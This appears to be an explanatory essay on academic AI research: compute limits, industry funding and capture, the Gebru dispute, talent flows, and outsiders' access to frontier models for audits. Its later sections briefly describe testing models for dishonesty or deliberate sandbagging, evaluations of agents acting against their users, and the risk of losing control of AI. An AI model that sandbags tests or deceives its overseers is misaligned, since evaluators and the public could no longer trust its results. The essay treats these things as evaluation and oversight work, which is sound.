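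The benchmark covered models of up to about seven billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated each model's training time without training it to completion. They found the largest batch of training examples that would fit in a GPU's memory, then timed a few passes through the model and a few updates of its weights. From these timings they calculated the time for one full training step and multiplied it by the number of steps in the original run, which was 143,000 for the Pythia models, a family of open language models built for research. The whole study used only about 2,000 GPU-hours.

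To make training faster without changing the recipe, they combined two groups of methods. The first group costs the user nothing:

- Compiling the model translates its operations into code suited to the particular GPU.
- Custom kernels are hand-written, faster versions of common operations. FlashAttention, for example, computes the transformer's attention step with less use of memory.
- A mode called TF32 speeds up 32-bit multiplication by ignoring the least significant digits.

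The second group saves memory but takes extra time:

- Activation checkpointing discards intermediate results and recalculates them when training needs them again.
- Sharding divides the model's weights and other training data among the GPUs, so that each no longer holds a full copy.
- Offloading moves some of this data to the computer's main memory.

Memory-saving methods can still speed up training overall, because the freed memory allows larger batches. The best of up to 22 combinations of settings was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median. A researcher who picked settings without testing them could easily double the length of a run.

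The main example is Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. Its developers used 64 GPUs for three days:

64 GPUs × 3 days = 192 GPU-days

Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100s could repeat the run in 18 days:

4 GPUs × 18 days = 72 GPU-days

With default settings, the same four chips would need 41 days, or 164 GPU-days, so most of the reduction in GPU-days comes from better settings. A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000 in 2024.

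The estimated training times, in days, rise steeply with the size of the model:

| Model | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Pythia-1B | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 170 | 77 | 32 |

These times are probably too optimistic. Khandelwal and colleagues put the compute for Pythia-1B at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP and the peak speed of an A100 at 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Four A100s running at peak speed would need 17.7 days, so the 18-day estimate implies that they run at 98% of peak. At a more usual 40%, the run would take about 44 days, close to the time with default settings. The estimate for eight RTX 3090s is 30 days, but by the same figures those chips would need 39 days even at full speed, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. Even if training takes longer than the table suggests, a billion-parameter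 model would remain within reach of a group willing to wait.

Training a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, would take 77 days on eight A100s, and few respondents could reserve them for that long. A controlled experiment needs at least two runs, one with the change under study and one without, which would occupy the machine for five months. Newer small models also train on more data. OLMo-1B, an open model about the same size as Pythia-1B, used ten times as much text, so training it on the same machine would take roughly six months instead of 18 days. Grok 4's training run was nearly 40,000 times as large as that of Pythia-6.9B.

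Khandelwal and colleagues want academics to find out which parts of a training recipe matter, rather than compete at that scale. Their example is CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that learned to match images with text. Researchers at first credited much of its success to its training objective, which rewards the model for telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. Controlled experiments published in 2023 showed that the objective contributed less than they had thought. The field might have learned this sooner if more groups had been able to run such comparisons. However, the researchers who ran the 2023 experiments worked at Google, so the example does not show universities doing this work.

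### Does scarcity help originality?

Some advocates go further and argue that a shortage of compute makes research more original, because it forces people to look for ideas that don't depend on scale. The best data on how much compute new ideas require come from Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He wanted to find out whether governments could slow AI progress by restricting compute. He listed 36 technical innovations used to pre-train two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments used in the paper that introduced each innovation.

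About half of these innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which four A100s running at 40% of their peak could complete in less than a day. The experiments for FlashAttention, which academics developed, would have taken the same four chips about two weeks. So a university group with ordinary hardware could, at least until recently, produce an idea that the largest developers went on to use.

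Barnett's list gives much less support to the claim that scarcity itself helps. Only seven of the 36 innovations came from academia. Five of those needed less hardware than eight H100s, but companies developed most of the other innovations that needed so little, including the transformer. Google's researchers had plenty of compute but needed little of it. Their success suggests, as the Georgetown result does, that talent and a good question matter more than a large cluster, but it gives no reason to think that having little compute is an advantage.

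These compute estimates are also lower bounds. Barnett counts only the experiments reported in the published papers, not the failed attempts before them or the later work that showed an idea worked at larger scale. Even by this measure, among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold each year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, nearly as many GPUs as Harvard's entire Kempner cluster has.

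Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, argues that machine learning conferences treat size and complexity as signs of quality, and so reject simple ideas that a small experiment could test properly. He proposes that researchers state an idea about how models work, derive a pattern that should appear if the idea is right, and run the smallest experiment that could reveal that pattern.

Diaz-Rodriguez gives a hypothetical example based on his own research. Theory about a very simple attention model suggests that a language model should stick more closely to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer. A researcher could test this with prompts of 10 to 200 tokens on a few older open-weight models, plus one model without attention, which should not show the effect. He expects reviewers to ask why the study had not used the latest commercial systems. One respondent to the Georgetown survey had similarly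 complained that reviewers reject papers for limited experiments when a lack of compute is what limits them.

Diaz-Rodriguez considers the objection that researchers can easily tune small, tailored experiments until they confirm a favourite idea. He replies that explicit predictions and negative controls, such as the model without attention, can make such experiments as rigorous as large benchmarks. He also rejects the view that unequal resources are a problem for funders and should not affect standards of evidence. He thinks standards that shut out many researchers make the science worse and less fair.

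Testing on small models works for ideas that have the same effect at every size, but some of the most important ideas do not. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The total was still less than 100-fold for small models even with other improvements from the literature included.

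Much of the missing gain came from the transformer, whose advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with scale. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute that leading models used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. A group that tested the transformer only at a small size would have seen a useful improvement but missed how important it was. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped those with little.

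Their own study nevertheless shows that university researchers can do useful work with little compute. A team mostly from MIT learned something about the largest models from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The team trained models of several sizes and extrapolated the trend, which reveals more than a single small experiment. The method works only if the trend continues far beyond the sizes anyone measured, and confirming that takes more compute.

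### Good science and checks on frontier systems

Critics of this view accept most of its evidence. Their main reply is that academics who can do excellent research with a few GPUs may still be unable to check the most capable commercial systems. Marciniak applies a harder test, which is whether universities can examine companies' claims, identify risks and develop alternatives without depending on the companies they evaluate. He argues that researchers may be formally free to study whatever they like and still lack the means to investigate the systems that affect public life.

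Advocates of small-scale research largely concede that building foundation models takes a lot of compute. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that compute constrains work on these models, although they say this affects only a small minority of AI researchers. That minority matters a great deal for oversight because it includes many of the people best placed to examine the models the public uses. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of research on training with limited resources, favors experiments that need little compute because more groups can repeat them, but does not claim that small systems can replace frontier infrastructure.

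Diaz-Rodriguez's experiment could support a general claim about how attention works, and older open-weight models are suitable evidence for that. Researchers can also narrow a scientific claim to fit the hardware they have. But an auditor who wants to know whether the latest commercial model wanders off topic in a long conversation has to test that model.

This reply does not show that such an audit needs a large cluster. The audit may depend more on skill and on access to the company's system, and the research on small models does not settle whether academics can get that access.

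## The view that dependence on companies matters more than scarcity

A university researcher with the skill and access to audit a commercial model may still have reasons to go easy on its developer. The developer may pay for the laboratory, employ the researcher part-time, or be the most likely future employer of the laboratory's students. Some critics think these ties threaten academic oversight more than a shortage of chips does. If they are right, a company that donates computing power to a university narrows the compute gap but also makes the university less independent.

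Companies supply much of what AI research needs: grants, cloud credits (vouchers for computing time on a company's servers), the models themselves, part-time posts for professors and jobs for graduates. Critics say this dependence could weaken oversight. Researchers may choose topics that sponsors like, or avoid criticising a company they rely on. If a paper has a co-author at a company, the company may have to approve it before publication. The people best able to judge the technology may also leave universities to work for the firms that sell it.

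### Whittaker's argument about capture

The best-known version of this argument comes from Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who is now president of the Signal Foundation. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argues that AI's celebrated advances came mainly from data and compute that a few large companies control, and owed little to new scientific ideas. Anyone who studies modern AI therefore depends on those companies, Whittaker argues, which gives the companies influence over universities and over what the public learns about the technology. She compares this to the Cold War, when the US military shaped what American academics studied and helped to punish dissenters.

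Whittaker accuses technology companies of co-opting critics as well as punishing them. She writes that they fund and promote their weakest critics, often "AI ethics" groups that take the industry's present form for granted. They also favour technical remedies such as "bias bounties", which treat discrimination as a software bug for engineers to fix. This excludes scholars who study how AI distributes power but have no computer science training.

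Her premise about scientific ideas is too strong, since the transformer was a new design. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, which fits her larger point about the companies with the most compute.

On social media, Whittaker has also criticised proposals to spend public money on researchers' access to the big companies' computing. She argues that people who call such access vital are repeating the companies' marketing, and asks whether AI justifies diverting money from libraries, parks and schools to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Her doubts about the technology's usefulness look less convincing now. Chandar and Frazier cite OpenAI's figure that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day worked by the company's median researcher. But if the models are that useful for research, academics with no other supplier depend on the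 companies even more.

*Capital and CHI* (2025) extends the capture argument to research on human-computer interaction. Like Whittaker's essay, it offers a theory of how companies influence a field rather than a measurement of that influence.

### The comparison with tobacco funding

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) tried to measure the ties between universities and large technology companies, using questions drawn from the history of the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, American tobacco companies promised to cooperate with health researchers and created a funding body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council could point to more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

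Much of that research was good. But the people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or that smoking was dangerous. They steered money towards the basic science of cancer and towards other suspected causes, such as keeping birds as pets. The council could therefore distort the literature without anyone falsifying a result, because scientists were honestly answering questions that did not threaten the sponsor. The motives behind the funding became public only through litigation in 1998.

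No comparable set of internal documents exists for the technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies intend to influence academia. They argue that the incentives distort research whether or not anyone intends it. They also concede that most people think technology companies have done society more good than harm, and that the harms of AI are harder to demonstrate than those of smoking.

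They counted financial ties instead of relying on internal documents. They listed the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, then searched the professors' websites and CVs for links to any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Direct funding meant a grant or award at any time in the professor's career. The broader category of financial ties also included company money during doctoral or postdoctoral training and any past employment, including internships and consulting.

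| Professors | Direct funding, among those with known sources | Any financial tie, among those with known sources |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Published on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 88% figure is less certain than the others. The paper's breakdown of it by university does not add up to the total, apparently because the Stanford and Berkeley rows repeat the ethics figures.

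These percentages exclude 118 of the 267 professors, for whom Abdalla and Abdalla found too little information to classify direct funding. If none of the 118 had ever received any, the true share would be 29%, and if all of them had, it would be 73%. The count also gives a small early-career award the same weight as a large current grant. So the paper goes beyond its data when it describes a majority of AI ethics faculty as "looking to Big Tech for money".

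The figures also don't suggest that companies single out ethicists. Professors who had published on AI ethics were no more likely to have had direct funding than AI professors in general. Subtracting the AI professors from the total leaves 66 other computer science professors, of whom 29 (44%) had had direct funding. The simplest explanation is that companies put more money into AI than into the rest of computer science, and ethicists receive some of it.

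Companies also fund the places where academics discuss AI. Abdalla and Abdalla found that FAccT, the main conference on the social effects of computing, had received funding from a large technology company every year. Ten of the 17 commentary articles on AI and society that they identified in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a past or present tie to such a company. According to Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, Birhane and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the highly cited machine learning papers they analyzed from 2018 and 2019 had a corporate tie, through either an author's employer or funding.

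Company money evidently reaches many leading academics, including those who write about AI's harms. It is less clear whether the money changed what they studied. A company may choose professors whose interests already match its own. Those professors would not have had to compromise, but the funding would still affect the field because they could hire more students and publish more.

Sometimes a gift itself shows a donor's influence on research topics. In 2021 Yale accepted $15.3 million from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman, for a programme on AI, emerging technologies and "national power". A Yale-affiliated scholar objected in Fortune (2022) that technology money already had too large a role in setting universities' agendas, and saw the gift as a step towards a "techno-military-industrial-academic complex". Schmidt had at least a joint say with Yale in the programme's subject, but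 its researchers may still reach conclusions he dislikes.

To find out whether company funding changes findings, researchers would need to compare company-funded studies with other studies of the same question. They could, for example, collect many measurements of bias in the same language models and check whether company-funded teams report less bias than other teams using similar methods. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a similar comparison for tobacco, in which symposia with tobacco sponsors were more skewed and of poorer quality than those without. They make no such comparison for AI, and the ties that Birhane and colleagues counted are not a substitute for one. The claim that company money biases academic findings about AI therefore rests on analogy with other industries.

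### Reluctance to criticise

Self-censorship is harder to measure than funding because it leaves no published record. Abdalla and Abdalla give the Vector Institute in Toronto as a possible example. Governments provide most of its money and industry about a third. The institute employs well-known fairness researchers, but Abdalla and Abdalla describe it as largely quiet about ethical problems that its funders cause.

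They accept that the funding may not be the reason, and the example is weak without a comparison. Institutes that take no company money may be just as quiet, because most research institutes rarely comment on particular firms. Still, the fear of losing money has some basis. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain that had sold tobacco to a minor.

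Abdalla and Abdalla prefer sequestration, which means ending or severely limiting financial relationships between companies and academics. They reject the common reply that researchers need only disclose their funding, because disclosure reveals a conflict without removing it and the information is easily lost. Schmidt, for example, once cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning who had paid for it.

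Their own data show how hard strict sequestration would be. If a university or government excluded everyone who had ever had a financial tie, only one of the 33 AI ethics professors with known funding sources would be left to advise it. A limit on current funding would be more practical and would target the relationships most likely to matter, since a professor who did an internship ten years ago has nothing to lose by criticising the company today.

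### Company approval and the departure of Timnit Gebru

Corporate influence is easiest to observe where a company can formally block a paper. Google reviews its employees' research before they publish it outside the company, and in 2020 it added a check for "sensitive topics". According to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), the company asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before studying topics such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race. In at least three cases, it asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

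*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), Insurance Journal's reprint of the Reuters story, lists bias in Google's own services among the sensitive topics. It also quotes a senior manager who told the researchers behind one study to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from real challenges.

These rules also affect university researchers. According to the statistics blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, Google's review seems to cover every paper with a Google co-author. A professor who writes a paper with a Google researcher would therefore need the company's permission to publish it, even if the professor has never taken Google's money.

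The most famous dispute over the review concerned "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote it with Google colleagues and outside academics. One of the academics, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, gave a draft to the press. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises its four concerns:

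- Training large models uses a lot of energy and money, which favours rich organisations.
- The training data are too large for anyone to document, so racist and sexist material is hard to find.
- Work on ever larger models draws effort away from systems that might understand language or learn from less data.
- Fluent text can deceive people, for instance in misinformation about an election.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the emails in which each side gave its account. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before she began writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. About two months later, managers called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract it within days. They would not say who had raised objections, and a manager could only read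 her the feedback from a confidential document. She wrote that she replied in detail and that the managers repeated the order without discussing her points.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, wrote that the team shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although reviewers need two weeks, and submitted it without waiting for their comments. The reviewers then found that it fell short of Google's standard because it discussed the environmental impact of large models but not later work on making them more efficient, and raised the problem of bias but not recent research on reducing it.

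The two sides also disagree about how Gebru left. She announced on 2 December 2020 that Google had forced her out. Dean wrote that she had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone it had consulted, and that the company had accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday. Google closed her email account before she got back.

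Nobody disputes that managers rejected a paper its authors had already submitted, but the managers' reasons are harder to judge. Peer reviewers often complain about missing references, but authors can usually add them, and Bender told MIT Technology Review that she was happy to add more to the paper's 128. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, said the company had checked his submissions for sensitive disclosures but never for the quality of the literature review.

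However, missing a review deadline and issuing an ultimatum could cause trouble at any employer. Much of Gebru's email concerns a wider dispute with Google over its treatment of women and Black employees, and Platformer reports that Google objected to the email itself as unfit for a manager. The case is good evidence that a company can try to block criticism by its staff, but weaker evidence that Google removed Gebru over the paper's argument.

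The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2021 FAccT conference despite Google's attempt to suppress it. One of the four names on it was "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru. *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, says the published version should not have upset anyone. If that is right, the episode is in one respect more worrying, because Google's managers objected to mild criticism.

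Gebru had earlier worked at Microsoft, where in 2018 she helped to document bias in commercial face recognition. Microsoft's product was among those that did badly, but the company did not prevent publication. Company researchers can therefore sometimes publish damaging findings about their employer, but they rely on its tolerance, which may not last.

The dispute also supports the reply that tenure protects academic critics. Bender, who had tenure, spoke on the record and said the affair was "underscoring the value of academic freedom". She asked MIT Technology Review not to name her Google co-authors for fear of repercussions. But tenure protects a professor's job, not the grants, cloud credits or model access that the research may need. It also doesn't cover doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who do much of the research and may soon apply for jobs at the companies they study.

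Outside pressure can also influence companies. Times Higher Education's *Can the academy rein in Big Tech?* credits the backlash over Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell with forcing the company to re-evaluate its practices. It also advises universities to check for conditions attached to industry funding.

### Professors and graduates who leave for companies

Companies can hire academics instead of trying to influence them. Chandar and Frazier use the name "Silicon Tower" for the small group of people with first-hand knowledge of the most advanced AI, and they report that friends and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Texas have left academic posts. Companies are now hiring academics from outside computer science too. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced he was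 joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the Fields Medal.

Tiku also reports that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, to study AI's effect on jobs. These hires matter for oversight because governments will want independent estimates of how many jobs AI destroys. The three will now produce research for officials and executives while working for companies with a large stake in their findings. Some observers told Tiku they worry company backing could distort the work.

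Examples like these cannot show how common such moves are. The best data cover new graduates and do not show a growing movement into industry. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024 and 31.59% into academia. The number of new AI PhDs rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and all of the increase was among those who went into academia.

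Stanford HAI also describes industry's share as flat, which cannot be right if academia took all the growth. Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* gives industry's share in 2022 as 77%. If the number of graduates going into industry stayed the same while the total rose by 22%, the share would fall to

77% ÷ 1.22 ≈ 63%

which almost exactly matches the 2024 figure. So it was probably the number that stayed flat, while the share fell by about 14 percentage points.

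Across computing as a whole, the share of new PhDs going into industry has changed little. The Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey tracks 63 North American departments and schools. Among their new PhDs with known jobs, 61.4% had gone into industry in 2025, compared with 60.4% in 2020. The same institutions awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, about 50% more than in 2020, so the number of graduates who stay out of industry has probably grown.

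These figures are only partly reassuring. They exclude professors who leave in mid-career and give every graduate equal weight, although a handful of specialists may matter most for judging frontier models. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* warns against focusing too much on stars, because teams do the most consequential scientific work. But an academic team may find it hard to continue if its leader leaves.

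Some professors divide their time between a university and a company. In her last annual address on the state of science, in June 2026, Marcia McNutt, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, urged universities to rethink their connections with industry. Computational Complexity's *The Industrialization of Academic Research* (2026), a blog post about the address, reports that she highlighted the University of Washington, where a large share of computer science professors work half-time at companies.

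The blogger understands why both sides want such posts but objects that academics "should not have two masters". A half-time post can give a professor access to company hardware and experience of how companies build their systems, both useful to a critic. The professor also has a second salary to lose and must follow the company's publication rules for work done as an employee. So three of the critics' four concerns could apply to the same person.

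People also leave the companies and take knowledge with them. Huxiu's *Why Have Top AI Researchers Begun to Defect from Their Own Companies?* (2026) reports that some former employees have founded independent auditing bodies such as AVERI. The Chinese article is based partly on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the eight thought that research on unemployment was better done outside the companies, the opposite of the choice the three economists made.

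But former employees may not be free to use what they know. Huxiu also reports that a company may require departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep equity they have already earned. Most of the moves it describes are to advocacy or new organisations rather than back to universities, so these departures may produce public critics without returning them to academia.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who spent his career in universities, called on researchers who care about safety to quit the leading developers. He admits that he long minimised colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue work he loved. Academics can be biased towards a technology because they helped to create it, even if their university refuses all company money.

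### Government money and its conditions

Defenders of the present arrangements can point out that universities do not depend mainly on company money, and that a department with several funders can survive the loss of one. Communications of the ACM describes federal funding as the main support for academic computing research in the United States. Official figures show that the federal government paid for about two thirds of it in 2024.

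However, an average can hide how heavily some researchers depend on companies. A theorist may rely entirely on public grants while a colleague who studies large language models gets nearly all of their computing from a company. Few academics could replace donated cloud credits, since most of those Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had no cloud budget. For the second researcher, scarcity causes the dependence, and fewer public grants would leave more people in that position.

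Public money can also come with conditions. According to Computational Complexity, the US Office of Management and Budget has proposed political review of all federal grant funding. A researcher whose findings embarrassed the government could then have as much to fear as one whose findings embarrassed Google. Whittaker's Cold War parallel supports this point, because the funder that shaped research then was the US military. The danger in her example came from relying on one powerful funder, and a university that replaced company money with money from a single ministry would face it too.

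Abdalla and Abdalla observe that critical research on a company's systems is close to impossible unless the company opens them up, so even an academic with ample public funding may need the company's goodwill. They suggest laws that would force companies to let unaffiliated academics analyse their systems. A researcher with a legal right of access could publish results the company dislikes without losing the ability to study its systems.

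## The view that access to models matters more than owning chips

Some researchers think that people who focus on chips confuse building a model with checking one. An accountant can audit an airline without knowing how to fly a plane. If the comparison holds, academics with a tiny fraction of a company's compute could hold that company to account, provided they have legal protection and can examine its models and records. Specialist bodies could take on work too large for a single laboratory. The many outside studies of BERT after Google released it support the argument for access.

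In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) develop the comparison with accountants. They want outside experts to have secure access to non-public information so that they can verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. Publishing more would not be enough, they argue, because some details should stay secret and others mean little to non-specialists. They point out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and product-testing laboratories. Some of the paper's authors work at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford, and others work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain from demand for audits.

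The comparison is weak because accountants work to settled standards. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no such standards exist for the risk of people losing control of AI. Companies make few claims about this risk that are precise enough to verify, and there is no agreed method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A checker therefore has to invent the test as well as run it. This work is closer to university research than to accountancy and may require more resources than the comparison suggests.

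### What each level of access can establish

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model by depth. At the shallowest level, a tester uses the product after its release, like any customer. That can be enough to show that the product has a particular fault, but it is a poor way to find out what the underlying model can do, because safety filters hide some abilities and usage limits restrict the number of tests. By the time a tester finds a dangerous ability, people may already be misusing it.

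With black-box access before release, the tester still sees only inputs and outputs, but the developer can make the test more informative. It can switch off the safety filters, provide a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, or show the reasoning the model writes before it answers. These measures help the tester distinguish a model that can't do something from one that refuses to.

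Rare behaviour is hard to find this way. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. The number of attempts, n, that gives a tester a 95% chance of seeing it at least once satisfies

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n = 0.95, so n ≈ 30,000

and that is for a single question. Grey-box access can shorten the work. It can include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, and multiplying these along a short answer gives the chance of that answer without any sampling. The shortcut only works for answers that the tester thought to check. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning the model on the tester's own data, which may bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

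White-box access lets testers see and change all of a model's internal activity. It includes gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. Testers can use these to look for signs that a model is being dishonest or "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). The evidence that such methods work comes from open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues write that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so it is reasonable to expect that it would be useful there, but this has not been shown.

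Internal test reports can show outsiders what a published safety score may not, such as whether the company tested the model with its filters on, or ran the test five times and reported the best result. Brundage and colleagues would extend audits beyond the model, letting auditors see how a company divides its compute, read records of its safety decisions and interview staff, because a model can cause harm inside a company that never releases it.

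| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The released product | That the version customers use has a particular fault |
| Black-box, before release | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with filters off and the model's reasoning visible | Whether the model shows a dangerous ability on the questions asked |
| Grey-box | Output probabilities, some internal activity, fine-tuning on chosen data | How likely specified answers are, and a better upper estimate of ability |
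| White-box | All internal activity and gradients, and freer retraining | Some hidden abilities and behaviour that outputs do not reveal |
| Documents and interviews | Test reports, data, safeguards, decision records | Whether the company's claims match its own evidence |

Developers can give researchers deeper access to a model without handing over its weights. Under "structured access", the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets approved researchers run certain tests through an interface, or invites them to work on its premises. Researchers are also developing tools that would let testers run computations on a model or dataset without seeing it. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools are probably still too slow and cumbersome for routine use at scale.

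No level of access gives certainty, and even evaluators with the best access still have to take some of what a developer tells them on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest corresponds to current best practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the researchers concede that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

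### What the EU code of practice asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, turns some of these ideas into commitments. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, but Meta declined. For models that could cause large-scale harm, signatories agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the code does not specify what kind of access each requires.

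In Charnock and colleagues' interpretation of the code, best practice, which they consider the minimum, means black-box access to several versions of the model, its written reasoning and basic documents. The state of the art adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed description of the company's own tests. They think frontier developers could provide this today without much risk. More innovative access would be white-box, with full internal reports. They admit that others could read the code differently and that they had only public information about what companies now provide.

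Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but developers have often allowed much less. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues think testers with so little time can usually find only obvious faults, because they cannot design new tests or repeat those that go wrong.

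Signatories also agree that, after release, they will give independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions, including the one with the fewest safeguards, and publish the criteria for choosing among applicants. An academic group could apply under those criteria without waiting for an invitation.

### Who gets deep access today

The outsiders with the deepest access mostly work for specialist organizations. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of its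 own risk assessors.

The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and is summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

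The project took two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. A small university group could match that staffing, but without access to the company's records it could not have reached the same conclusion, however much hardware it had. For this kind of oversight, at least, access clearly matters more than owning chips.

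Readers outside Anthropic, however, cannot check the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and the withheld items include intermediate measurements and estimates of algorithmic progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

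Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. Readers of the public version could not see how close to two the estimate was. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

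METR has published unwelcome findings before. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it relied on provided little evidence about the level of risk.

The amount of redaction also varies widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents might act against the companies that use them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's account of the terms, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies approved the release of non-public evidence but had no editorial control. Except where the report says otherwise, METR had no further redacted information that mattered to its conclusions. A company's pace of research is probably a more valuable trade secret than its agents' behaviour, which may explain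 why Anthropic held back so much more in November.

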